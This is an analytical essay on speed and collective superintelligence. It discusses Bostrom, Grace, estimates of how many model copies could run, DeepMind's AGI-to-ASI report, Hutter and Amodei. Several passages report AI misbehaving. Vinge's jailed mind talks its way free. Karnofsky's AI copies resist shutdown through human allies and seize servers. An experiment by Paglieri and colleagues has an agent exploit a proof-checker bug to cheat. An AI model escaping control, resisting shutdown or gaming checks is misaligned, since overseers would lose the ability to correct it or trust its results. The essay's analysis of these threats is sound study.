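# Speed and collective superintelligence: what follows from imagining faster or more numerous humans

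## Three forms of superintelligence and how they build on human minds

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across a wide range of general cognitive tasks. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, defined the term this way in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He conceded that the definition is vague because very different systems could satisfy it, so in the third chapter he separates three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better in how it thinks.

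Speed and collective superintelligence have a special place in arguments about advanced AI because people can reason about them without a theory of intelligence. Most people know roughly what a capable colleague gets done in a day. If they imagine that colleague running a thousand times faster, or a thousand such colleagues, some conclusions about what the resulting system could do seem to follow. People disagree about how many of those conclusions are justified, and much of the disagreement concerns the kind of work the system has to do.

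### Earlier versions of the distinction

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who started the modern discussion in 1965, did not divide superintelligence into forms. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and he called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires only that the machine be a better designer than people are, whether because it thinks faster or because it thinks more deeply.

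In a 1985 article on the time scale of artificial intelligence, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, compared future machines quantitatively with a single person and with the whole community of computer scientists. He also calculated how progress might proceed once such machines did the research themselves.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called a mind that merely thinks fast "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" meant more than running a human-equivalent mind at a higher clock speed. He drew this distinction while arguing that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman mind. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, he argued, then over some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Three of those years would last about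 a minute and a half for the jailers. This argument requires only greater speed, but Vinge believed that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future, and he illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed. He also guessed, without giving a reason, that a weakly superhuman entity would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million-fold speed-up would still give it tens of thousands of years of experience.

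David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, drew a similar distinction between speed explosions and intelligence explosions in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. In a speed explosion, faster machines design still faster ones. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the newest processors. The first doubling takes two years of outside time, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years if physical limits didn't stop them. The designers become faster but no more intelligent. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last. Chalmers held that either explosion could in principle happen without the other.

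### Multiplying a human mind

Bostrom's simplest case of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a software model of a particular brain detailed enough to do that brain's intellectual work. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints his figures. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

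Bostrom's arithmetic is correct. A thousand years divided by a million is a little under nine hours, and a four-hour afternoon at ten thousand times speed contains about four and a half years. His example of a friend dropping a teacup is a little less accurate. He says the emulation would watch the cup drift towards the carpet for several hours, but a cup that falls one metre lands in just under half a second, which is about seventy-five minutes at ten thousand times speed.

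Factors of this size come from comparing hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, a rate about ten million times higher. This leaves room for a large speed-up, but the speed of an actual emulation would also depend on how many cycles a processor needs to imitate one neuron, which may be a great many.

The physical world would seem slow to a mind at these speeds, and Bostrom expects it to prefer digital objects, or very small tools, which can move faster than large ones. Light is roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so to a mind sped up a million times, a signal to the far side of the globe would seem to take about as long as the flight does to a human passenger. Minds that wanted to work together would therefore benefit from running on computers in the same building.

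Collective superintelligence is, in Bostrom's view, less clear as a concept than speed superintelligence but more familiar in practice. Everyone has dealt with firms, teams and government departments and has some sense of which problems they can solve, while no one has met a human-level mind that runs at a different speed. A group improves when it has more members, better members or better organisation. But Bostrom sets a very high threshold for "superintelligence". A conference format that helped scholars exchange information or a teaching method that fitted a six-hour school day into four hours would not come near it, and even a 50% increase in the world's population would fall short.

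Bostrom's example of a collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, a planet with our communication and coordination technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and proportionally more people of slightly less talent. Bostrom does not claim that such a society would be wise. A vast, well-coordinated body of knowledge workers could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, yet neglect the precautions needed to avoid destroying itself.

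Both thought experiments start with human beings. The emulation changes how fast a person runs, and MegaEarth changes how many people there are. Everything else stays the same, including how people reason and what they can understand, so the extrapolation feels safe.

Quality superintelligence cannot be imagined by multiplying a human quantity such as speed or number. Bostrom calls the notion murky and approaches it by analogy. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet none of these animals has complex language or makes long-term plans. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune although the rest of their cognition is normal, which suggests that some talents depend on specialised circuitry that general processing power cannot replace. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far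 above humans as humans are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. These comparisons make it plausible that differences in quality exist and matter a great deal, but they provide no scale for measuring them.

In *Superintelligence 5*, her notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) wrote that it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) makes the related objection that Bostrom uses "intelligence" sometimes for the whole bundle of human cognitive abilities, sometimes for a single measurable quantity, and sometimes for skill in prediction and planning. If intelligence is a bundle of partly independent skills, there is no single number that a machine could keep raising. A reader replied that a machine could improve on several variables at once. This may answer the objection to self-improvement,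 but it does not help with extrapolation, because "ten times better" has no meaning until somebody says how the variables combine.

Quality and speed superintelligence can also seem less distinct than their definitions suggest. Bostrom grants in an endnote that a human with enough time and paper could carry out any computation by hand, and the reading group asked whether a quality superintelligence is then just a very fast human. The best answer in the discussion was that carrying out a procedure differs from working out which procedure to carry out. For example, a monkey with an unlimited computer still wouldn't know how to use it to get bananas.

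### One job sooner, or more jobs a day

Whether ten times the speed is worth as much as ten times the people depends on how the steps of a job relate to each other. In parallel work, different workers can do the steps at the same time, while in serial work the steps must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last.

Grace compares the ways of being more intelligent with the ways of being a better baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Suppose a wedding cake takes ten hours of handwork, ignoring oven time. Ten bakers who each make one cake will have ten cakes after ten hours, but the first customer waits the full ten hours. A single baker working ten times as fast also finishes ten cakes in ten hours, but has the first ready after one hour. Both arrangements have the same output per day, which engineers call throughput. They call the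 wait for any one item latency. Extra bakers raise throughput but do little for latency unless they can share the work on a cake, and sharing is limited because nobody can ice a tier that another baker has not yet built.

The same reasoning explains why 100 people working for a day differ from one person working for 100 days, although both add up to 100 person-days. On day 60, the lone worker can use what she learned in the previous 59. She has dropped the approaches that failed and no longer has to look up the basics. Each of the 100 people has only one day from the same starting point, and none of them can use what the others find until someone passes it on. They can check 100 invoices in the time one person takes to check one, but they can't learn Hungarian in a day by each learning a hundredth of it.

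Let W be the total work in a job and L the length of its longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before, both measured in days for one person at ordinary speed. A team of N people needs at least W/N days or L days, whichever is longer. One person at k times ordinary speed needs W/k days, regardless of L. The results for a job of 100 person-days are as follows.

| How the job hangs together | 100 people at ordinary speed | One person at 100 times the speed |
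|---|---|---|
| 100 independent one-day pieces | 1 day | 1 day |
| Longest chain of dependent steps: 40 days | at least 40 days | 1 day |
| Every step needs the one before | 100 days | 1 day |

The table gives optimistic estimates for both the team and the fast worker. It leaves out the time the team would spend communicating and the time the fast worker would spend waiting for anything outside her own head.

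Grace concluded that a comparable speed intelligence can do whatever a collective can, at least as well. She tested this on finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at normal speed find it only a bit sooner than one. The best counterexample she could think of was diversity, since members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches. She answered that one fast system could try different approaches at different times. Bostrom gives diversity more weight and says collectives are strong at tasks that combine many perspectives and skills.

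Grace seems to be right about pure thought, provided that the fast mind has time to learn what the others know. Her conclusion does not carry over to work that needs many bodies. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* notes that a company can sell coffee in thousands of places at once, which one barista cannot do, however fast they think. It also notes that, conversely, no number of people working together will ever program an operating system in one minute. Grace's claim is also limited to "comparable" cases, so it covers a mind at ten times speed against ten people, but not against a million.

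### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares his three forms by their "reach". A superintelligence's direct reach is what it can do itself, and its indirect reach also includes what it could do by first building a superintelligence of another form.

Bostrom declines to rank the three forms by direct reach, because so much depends on how fast the speed superintelligence is and how large the collective one is. Other things being equal, he expects speed superintelligence to excel at long sequences of steps and collective superintelligence at jobs that break into separate parts. He does think quality superintelligence is, "in some vague sense", the most capable, since it could solve problems that are for practical purposes beyond the other two. He expects a loose collective to fail at problems that have many interdependent parts and steps that can't be checked separately.

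Bostrom takes the indirect reach of all three forms to be equal, because any form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others. For example, if a quality superintelligence can do something directly, a speed superintelligence can get it done by building a quality superintelligence and giving it the task. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, assuming people eventually manage to build some form of superintelligence. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence of any form could create the others sooner than humans could create their first.

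The argument assumes that designing a better kind of mind is within the direct reach of fast or numerous human-like minds. That is a reasonable bet if the design can proceed by many modest improvements that people can test, but a poor one if it depends on an insight that human minds cannot have. Bostrom supports the bet by noting that fairly minor changes in brain volume and wiring separate humans from other apes, so large gains may not need a wholly alien design. Even if he is right, equal indirect reach means only that each form can eventually achieve the same things, and one system might need a week to do so while another needs a century.

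### Is humanity already a collective superintelligence?

If eight billion people with universities and an internet have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, and can already do far more than any individual, it is fair to ask whether they are one. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. He pointed out that one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he accepted that a system of many intellects could qualify, and he excluded today's institutions only because they did not perform well enough. He also defined the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and he allows that by a Pleistocene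 standard humanity might already be approaching superintelligence.

Grace found this strange, because a threshold that changes over time and differs between a group and a single mind seemed unlikely to be useful in an argument. If something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, one should expect something similar when an organisation reaches it, and she could not tell from the book whether Bostrom thought organisations had already done so. A member of the group replied that Wal-Mart and South Korea have more general problem-solving power than any living person but are unlikely to improve themselves explosively, and that Bostrom's real concern is a system outside humanity that could outperform all of it. Grace accepted the prediction about organisations but asked for the reason. She noted that the usual arguments for an intelligence explosion contain nothing specific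 to software, so anyone who applies them to AI but not to companies should explain the difference, though she did not think an explanation would be hard to find.

Her question shows that superintelligence can be measured against one person or against civilisation as a whole, two standards that are easy to confuse. A large firm is already superhuman at many tasks compared with one person, and a modest number of cooperating AI copies could be too. Civilisation is a far higher standard. Bostrom says that a 50% increase in the population of 2014, which would have added about three and a half billion people, would not have been enough. Several million copies of an average person, thinking at ordinary speed and cooperating no better than people do, would fall far short of his standard. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the copies, because most of those additional billions would not have been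 doing research, while every copy could be a specialist who works around the clock. But the case for calling the copies superintelligent would then rest mainly on their talent, speed or coordination, and only a little on their number.

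## The case that speed and numbers are enough

Even if many human-level minds would not amount to a superintelligence, they might if they were also fast. People who argue this way may compare the result with a large organisation instead of the whole of civilisation, and they don't think any single copy has to be cleverer than a person.

| Step | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| An AI system can do the intellectual work of a capable person who works from a computer. | Starting assumption |
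| The computers that trained the system can run a very large number of copies of it. | Hardware |
| Each copy can run much faster than a person thinks. | Hardware |
| Computing power and efficiency keep growing, so the copies become faster or more numerous even if the model itself stops improving. | Hardware |
| Most important problems give way to enough thinking at the human level. | Usefulness |
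| The copies can divide a problem, check each other's work and combine the results without losing most of what they gained. | Usefulness |
| Experiments, machines and people outside the computer respond quickly enough to keep the extra thinking from going to waste. | Usefulness |
| Together, the copies outperform the best large groups of people at almost every intellectual task. | Conclusion |

None of these steps requires a new kind of thinking. Human organisations also provide some evidence for the claims about usefulness. Nobody could design an airliner alone, yet groups of ordinarily intelligent engineers do it regularly, so dividing and merging intellectual work must be possible to some extent. A defender of the argument only has to claim that the gains continue well past the size and speed of existing organisations.

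Anyone can roughly check the hardware premises with arithmetic. The premises about usefulness are harder to check, and a critic can accept that a company will run a million copies while denying that the last half million would add much. These premises may also hold in some fields but not others. If thinking is the bottleneck in mathematics but not in medicine, the copies would be superintelligent at mathematics but would only amount to a very large research staff in medicine.

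### Counting the copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Their parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To generate one token, a computer does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, training therefore costs about 6ND operations, while generating a token costs about 2N. In the time that training took, the same machines could generate

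6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The number of copies of a model that its training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs a correspondingly larger cluster to finish training in the same time.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days on one cluster. Over the next 100 days, the same cluster could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5 million a second. If each copy of the model generates 10 tokens a second, the developer could run a little over 500,000 copies.

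Ten tokens a second is seven or eight words a second, so each copy would write faster than people talk. Whether it would also think faster depends on how one measures human thought. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second, slightly faster than these copies. The copies would make up for this by working all 168 hours of the week. A full-time employee works about 40, so 500,000 copies would put in the hours of about 2.1 million employees. In theory, the developer could instead run 5,000 copies at 1,000 tokens a second.

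The calculation assumes that the chips are always busy with arithmetic, but in practice memory often slows them down. During training, a chip processes many tokens at once and can reuse each parameter it fetches. A running copy writes its tokens one after another, and the machine has to fetch the parameters again for each one. Running many copies side by side lets them share each fetch, but it takes a lot of fast memory. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, estimates that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 probably have several trillion parameters, and that each linked group of chips needs several terabytes of fast memory to run them efficiently. Trading number for speed is also inefficient, because fetching the parameters for only a few very fast copies leaves much of the machine's arithmetic capacity idle.

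Long contexts reduce the number of copies further. A model's context is the text it can draw on while it works. The figure of two operations per parameter does not include the computation needed to refer back to that text, which grows with the text's length. Each copy also needs memory for its own context, so a copy halfway through a long project takes up much more of a machine than one answering a short question.

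The calculation also treats every token as equally useful, although current models often write long stretches of reasoning before they answer. If a copy needed twenty tokens for a step that took a person the equivalent of one, the 500,000 copies would do the work of 25,000. However, the calculation omits the computing power that developers now also use to train models by trial and error on tasks. This takes a great deal of it, so a real training cluster may be larger than 6ND implies and could run more copies.

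Copies would also have to compete with other uses for the chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* disputes the common assumption that a developer will train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on the same machines. A company trying to improve its models also needs chips for experiments, for further training, and for serving the paying customers who cover its costs. Allowing for such uses, AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on only 6% of its computing power, with 35% going to experiments and 20% to generating training data. At the same 6% share, the cluster in the 100-day example would run about 31,000 copies.

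A second way to count starts with the computing power that a company has for running its models. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models could process in a day. They divided this by the number of tokens that a human worker in effect processes while reading, thinking and writing. The article gives 7 million workers in the text and tens of millions in the summary, so the estimate is loose. It also applies only to the narrow set of tasks that the models could already do. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked in the title of its analysis whether there would be work for them.

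These estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, but even the low ones describe a workforce the size of a large company. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic assumes millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. The hardware premises therefore look fairly safe, if somebody builds the human-level system.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run. He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of advanced AI by comparison with biology. He assumed that training the system would take 10^30 operations and that running it would take 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10^30 operations would run one copy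 for 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years. The developer could use the computing power that went into training to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The 100-day example gives about 143,000 years of running time, roughly 2,200 times less. Both estimates use the same method but assume different amounts of training. If Karnofsky's copies also generated 10 tokens a second, the compute he assumes for running each copy would fit a model with 5 trillion parameters. His training compute would be enough to train that model on about 33 quadrillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in the 100-day example. The more training compute a system needs to reach the human level, the more copies its developer can then run with that compute. A developer could therefore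 run far fewer copies of a system that learned as efficiently as a child.

Karnofsky expected the population to grow from there. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware, which might take their number into the billions. He compared them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

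Karnofsky aimed to show that AI could defeat humanity even if no system were much more intelligent than a person. He thought that if people tried to switch off the servers, a large population of AIs would probably find a way to keep running, for example by persuading human allies to rent property and machines for them. He thought running only a few copies could also be dangerous, since one that broke into enough servers could copy itself and start earning money to pay for more.

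Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate with one another, so his argument doesn't support the premise that copies can work together well. His conclusion also differs from the claim that the copies are superintelligent. If he is right, numbers alone could make human-level AI dangerous, even if the copies couldn't outthink the best human research groups. An army can similarly win a war by outnumbering its enemy without being able to solve any problem the enemy couldn't.

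### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report first released in June 2026 and since revised, addresses this question. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as intelligent as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for a system that exceeds large groups of experts in virtually every field of human activity. Under this definition, a single ASI can consist of millions of copies.

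To make the bar concrete, they require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The 2010 limit is needed because a group with unlimited time and technology could build an ASI and have it solve the problem. The bar is high compared with any individual, but much lower than Bostrom's.

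Genewein and colleagues also list advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. Such minds can take in several books in seconds, hold far more in working memory than people can, and move to better hardware. More computing power can speed up their thinking, either by running the steps faster or by running more of them side by side. Three of these advantages matter most for the argument from human-level copies:

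- Speed shortens long chains of reasoning, which extra workers cannot do.
- Lossless replication copies what a system has learned along with its program. A developer could train one specialist and then start as many more as a project needed, whereas a university has to teach each new student from the beginning.
- Shared experience lets copies store, exchange and replay what any of them has seen. Copies of the same model can even pool the adjustments that learning makes to their parameters.

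If a median-level system can become an expert in one subject through training, the developer pays for that training only once, because the trained system can be copied. This replication advantage answers the objection that a crowd of median people should not outperform a crowd of experts.

Genewein and colleagues then consider what would happen if models stopped improving at the human level while computing power kept growing. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times, investment about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute. At that rate, a developer that could run only 1,000 copies at first could run 10,000 after a year. After five years it could run 100 million, or a million copies each a hundred times faster. Genewein and colleagues find it hard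 to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would not amount to a step from AGI to ASI.

The proposed bar, fifty thousand experts working for ten years, amounts to 500,000 years of labour. A million copies running at a hundred times human speed would do that much work in less than two days. Some of the experts' work may have taken ten years because each step depended on the last, but each copy would do ten years of thinking in about 37 days. The copies would therefore be far ahead in both total work and the longest chain of thought they could complete. They could still fall short if they cooperated badly, if they had to wait for the outside world, or if the problem needed an idea that none of them could have.

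### The report's own objections

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the main question may be whether scaling can continue for long enough, rather than whether it would suffice. Their example needs five years of growth, which depends on investment, energy and chip production. Even with enough chips, moving data between memory and processors, or between thousands of linked processors, could eventually take longer than the calculations.

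Elsewhere in the report they are less confident that more copies would be enough. They treat it as an open question whether groups of AI agents can handle most research and development or only a fairly narrow set of tasks. Larger groups need more organising and bureaucracy, so the returns may diminish quickly. Human groups also benefit from their members' different skills, and nobody yet knows how far copies of one model can reproduce this. AI groups today gain efficiency mostly by working in parallel, with little real specialisation. They call for "multi-agent scaling laws", which would describe how a group's abilities grow with its size. Without such laws, the claim about millions of copies rests mainly on intuition, though a reasonable one for numbers this large.

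Extra thinking time has limits too. According to the report, performance levels off fairly soon as today's models get more computing power to work on one question, so such a model would gain little from running a hundred times longer. The starting assumption of a human-level system partly excludes this case, since a person who works on a problem for a year usually gets further than one who works on it for a day. But this plateau means that a developer cannot turn a current model into a speed superintelligence just by running it faster.

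A more basic objection is what the report calls the abstraction barrier. Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors, suggests that systems trained on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. The report considers it highly improbable, for example, that a model trained on an equally large body of text containing only the science known before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. It adds that a large collective might still reach superintelligence even if the barrier kept every individual copy at the human level. That seems right for problems that people could solve with existing concepts and enough labour. It is much less convincing for problems that need a new concept, because a million copies that all lack the ability to form one would not obviously gain it by talking to each other.

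Fast communication between copies is an advantage only if the group can also tell good results from bad ones. The report describes an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became hard, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

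The authors think that greater numbers can overcome one objection, which is that research tends to get harder as a field matures. Economists estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. A company could start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or wait a little over a year for effective compute to grow by that much. The authors note that this applies only to the thinking part of research, since artificial researchers still have to run experiments and wait for the results. They also expect that accidents or public opposition could lead governments to slow AI development.

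### What a speed-up looks like from inside

Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the report, had examined the idea of speed 14 years earlier in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Hutter imagines a society of uploaded human minds living in a simulated world. If someone doubles the computing power and uses it to speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their thoughts, conversations and clocks all keep the same pace relative to each other. If they can observe the real world, they see it slow down, and the people there look slower "but not dumber".

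If the extra computing power goes into more inhabitants instead, nobody becomes faster, and each individual's intelligence is still limited by the computing power available to it. The larger society may produce more inventions per year of outside time, but Hutter does not conclude that it must become more intelligent as a whole. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he sees no clear sign that adding individuals keeps raising intelligence without limit, or that decisions get better as more individuals take part.

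Speed has a different effect when the mind runs faster but its environment does not. To a chemist who thinks at a hundred times normal speed, a day-long experiment would seem to take a hundred days. She would have much more time to plan it and interpret the result, but she would get only one result for every hundred days of thought. Hutter describes this as a trade in which decisions become better reasoned but less well informed relative to the time spent thinking. He suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information, however long they think about it.

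When someone working at normal speed sets the deadline, extra speed can look the same as extra ability. If a minister needs advice in five minutes, an adviser at a hundred times normal speed has more than eight hours to prepare it. The minister gets better advice even though the adviser is no cleverer. Hutter asks whether a program that gives exactly the same answers as another, only sooner, is more intelligent, and concludes that it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence.

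Hutter points out that outsiders could, for a time, record a fast society and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. He thinks they could understand what they saw if intelligence had an upper limit and humans were already near it, which he considers unlikely. But if the society consisted of copies no cleverer than people, outsiders should be able to understand the recording even without such a limit. An expert could follow any one copy's reasoning when it was slowed to human speed, although a million copies running at a hundred times that speed would produce 100 million years of reasoning every year.

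A speed-up is therefore noticeable only when the fast minds deal with something that still runs at its old pace, such as a deadline, a rival, a disease or a laboratory experiment. DeepMind's bar involves such a comparison, because it measures the system against human experts working at ordinary speed. A system of human-level copies that cleared this bar could seem unremarkable to its members. They would work in a very large research institute with colleagues of ordinary ability, and every delivery from outside would seem to take months.

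## The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the returns to intelligence it assumes

Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" resembles this research institute, except that its staff are far from ordinary. Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, introduced the phrase in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what AI could achieve if all goes well. The phrase sums up what he means by "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He gives powerful AI six properties:

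- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, and it asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
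- Its developer can run millions of copies on the computers that trained it, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained for particular specialities.

This definition combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence: speed, numbers and, through the comparison with Nobel laureates, quality. Most laureates are outstanding in one field and unremarkable in many others, so even a single copy running at human speed would have a range that no person has ever had. That advantage is small next to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, Bostrom's standard for quality superintelligence, but it still matters when extrapolating from human minds. If Amodei's country cured cancer, that alone would not show that a country of competent but ordinary researchers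 could have done it.

Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed is easier to defend for reading and writing than for thinking. He took it from the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. At 500 words a page, they wrote 25 words a second, which is far faster than anyone types but only two and a half times the 10 words a second that AI 2027's forecast implies for human thought.

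### Marginal returns and the five limits

Amodei rejects two simple answers to how fast such a country could solve problems. The first is that it would transform the world within seconds or days. He objects that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, however clever the people are. The second is that data and social factors already limit progress so tightly that extra intelligence would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this concern, though he doubts they fully believe it. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act on their conclusions.

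To find a position between the two, Amodei borrows a concept from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output that a little more of it brings while all other inputs stay the same. If an air force has 100 planes and 60 pilots, each of the next 40 pilots lets it fly one more plane, and pilots beyond that add nothing. Amodei suggests asking how much sooner or better people would reach a goal if they applied slightly more intelligence to it and changed nothing else.

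He lists five things that could run short, as the planes do, and suggests that intelligence might eventually find ways around some of them.

| Limit | Amodei's example | What intelligence might do about it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments depend on earlier ones | Replace animal experiments with faster ones on cells |
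| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them | Help build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Very little in the general case |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
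| Physical laws | The speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit | Nothing |

Chaos provides the clearest case of low returns. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting conditions extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

Amodei uses the word "intelligence" for the country's talent, speed and numbers, although the returns to each can differ within one project. Like Hutter's chemist, a faster biologist would still have to wait a week for a week-long cell culture. More biologists could run a hundred cultures in that week, given enough laboratory space. A more talented biologist might choose the one culture that makes the other 99 unnecessary.

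### The biology case

Biology is Amodei's most detailed example. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement, rather than a tool for analysing data. This is his answer to the many biologists who have doubted that AI would help them much, on the grounds that better analysis cannot make up for poor data.

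He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things precisely, such as genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes they would come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers. As evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck or lengthy experiments. Many could have come years earlier, and successful projects often began with little money or attention. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so different groups could pursue them at the same time.

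This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. One discovery helps a scientist attract money and good students for the next, so repeated success partly reflects resources. CRISPR, his main example of a delay, also supports him less than he implies. He writes that biologists had known of it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Japanese researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but did not know what they were for. Biologists proposed a role in bacterial immunity only in 2005, after sequencing many more genomes, and confirmed it by experiment in 2007. The key paper on using CRISPR to cut chosen DNA sequences appeared in 2012. A cleverer biologist might have shortened the last five to seven years, but for much of the earlier period biologists lacked the data they needed.

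Amodei uses the tenfold rate to forecast that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He expects this "compressed 21st century" to bring prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, the end of most cancer and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. The forecast requires the rest of biology to speed up as much as the major discoveries do. If major discoveries accounted for half of progress, and only they came ten times as often, overall progress would be only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei applies the tenfold rate to the whole field because he thinks nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries.

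He worries less about clinical trials than one might expect. He argues that trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well and received approval in nine months.

He also considers why the speed-up should not be a hundredfold. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would mean progress at a hundred times the present pace or more, but the first allows more time to wait for experiments. Suppose that every new therapy needs four consecutive rounds of experiments, each lasting nine months. No therapy can then be ready in less than three years, however many copies work on it, but the copies can develop a thousand therapies in that time if they have enough laboratories.

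### How large the returns would have to be

Amodei does not calculate how much extra thinking his country would bring to biology, but his figures permit a rough estimate. Suppose that 10,000 living biologists can make discoveries of the kind he describes, and that between 100,000 and a million copies work on biology at 10 to 100 times human speed. The amount of thinking at this level would then rise by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. If the pace of progress grows as some power *a* of the amount of thinking, then

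speed-up = (increase in thinking)^*a*.

Setting the speed-up to ten gives the following results.

| Increase in thinking | Value of *a* | Gain in pace from doubling the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.50 | 41% |
| 1,000 times | 0.33 | 26% |
| 10,000 times | 0.25 | 19% |

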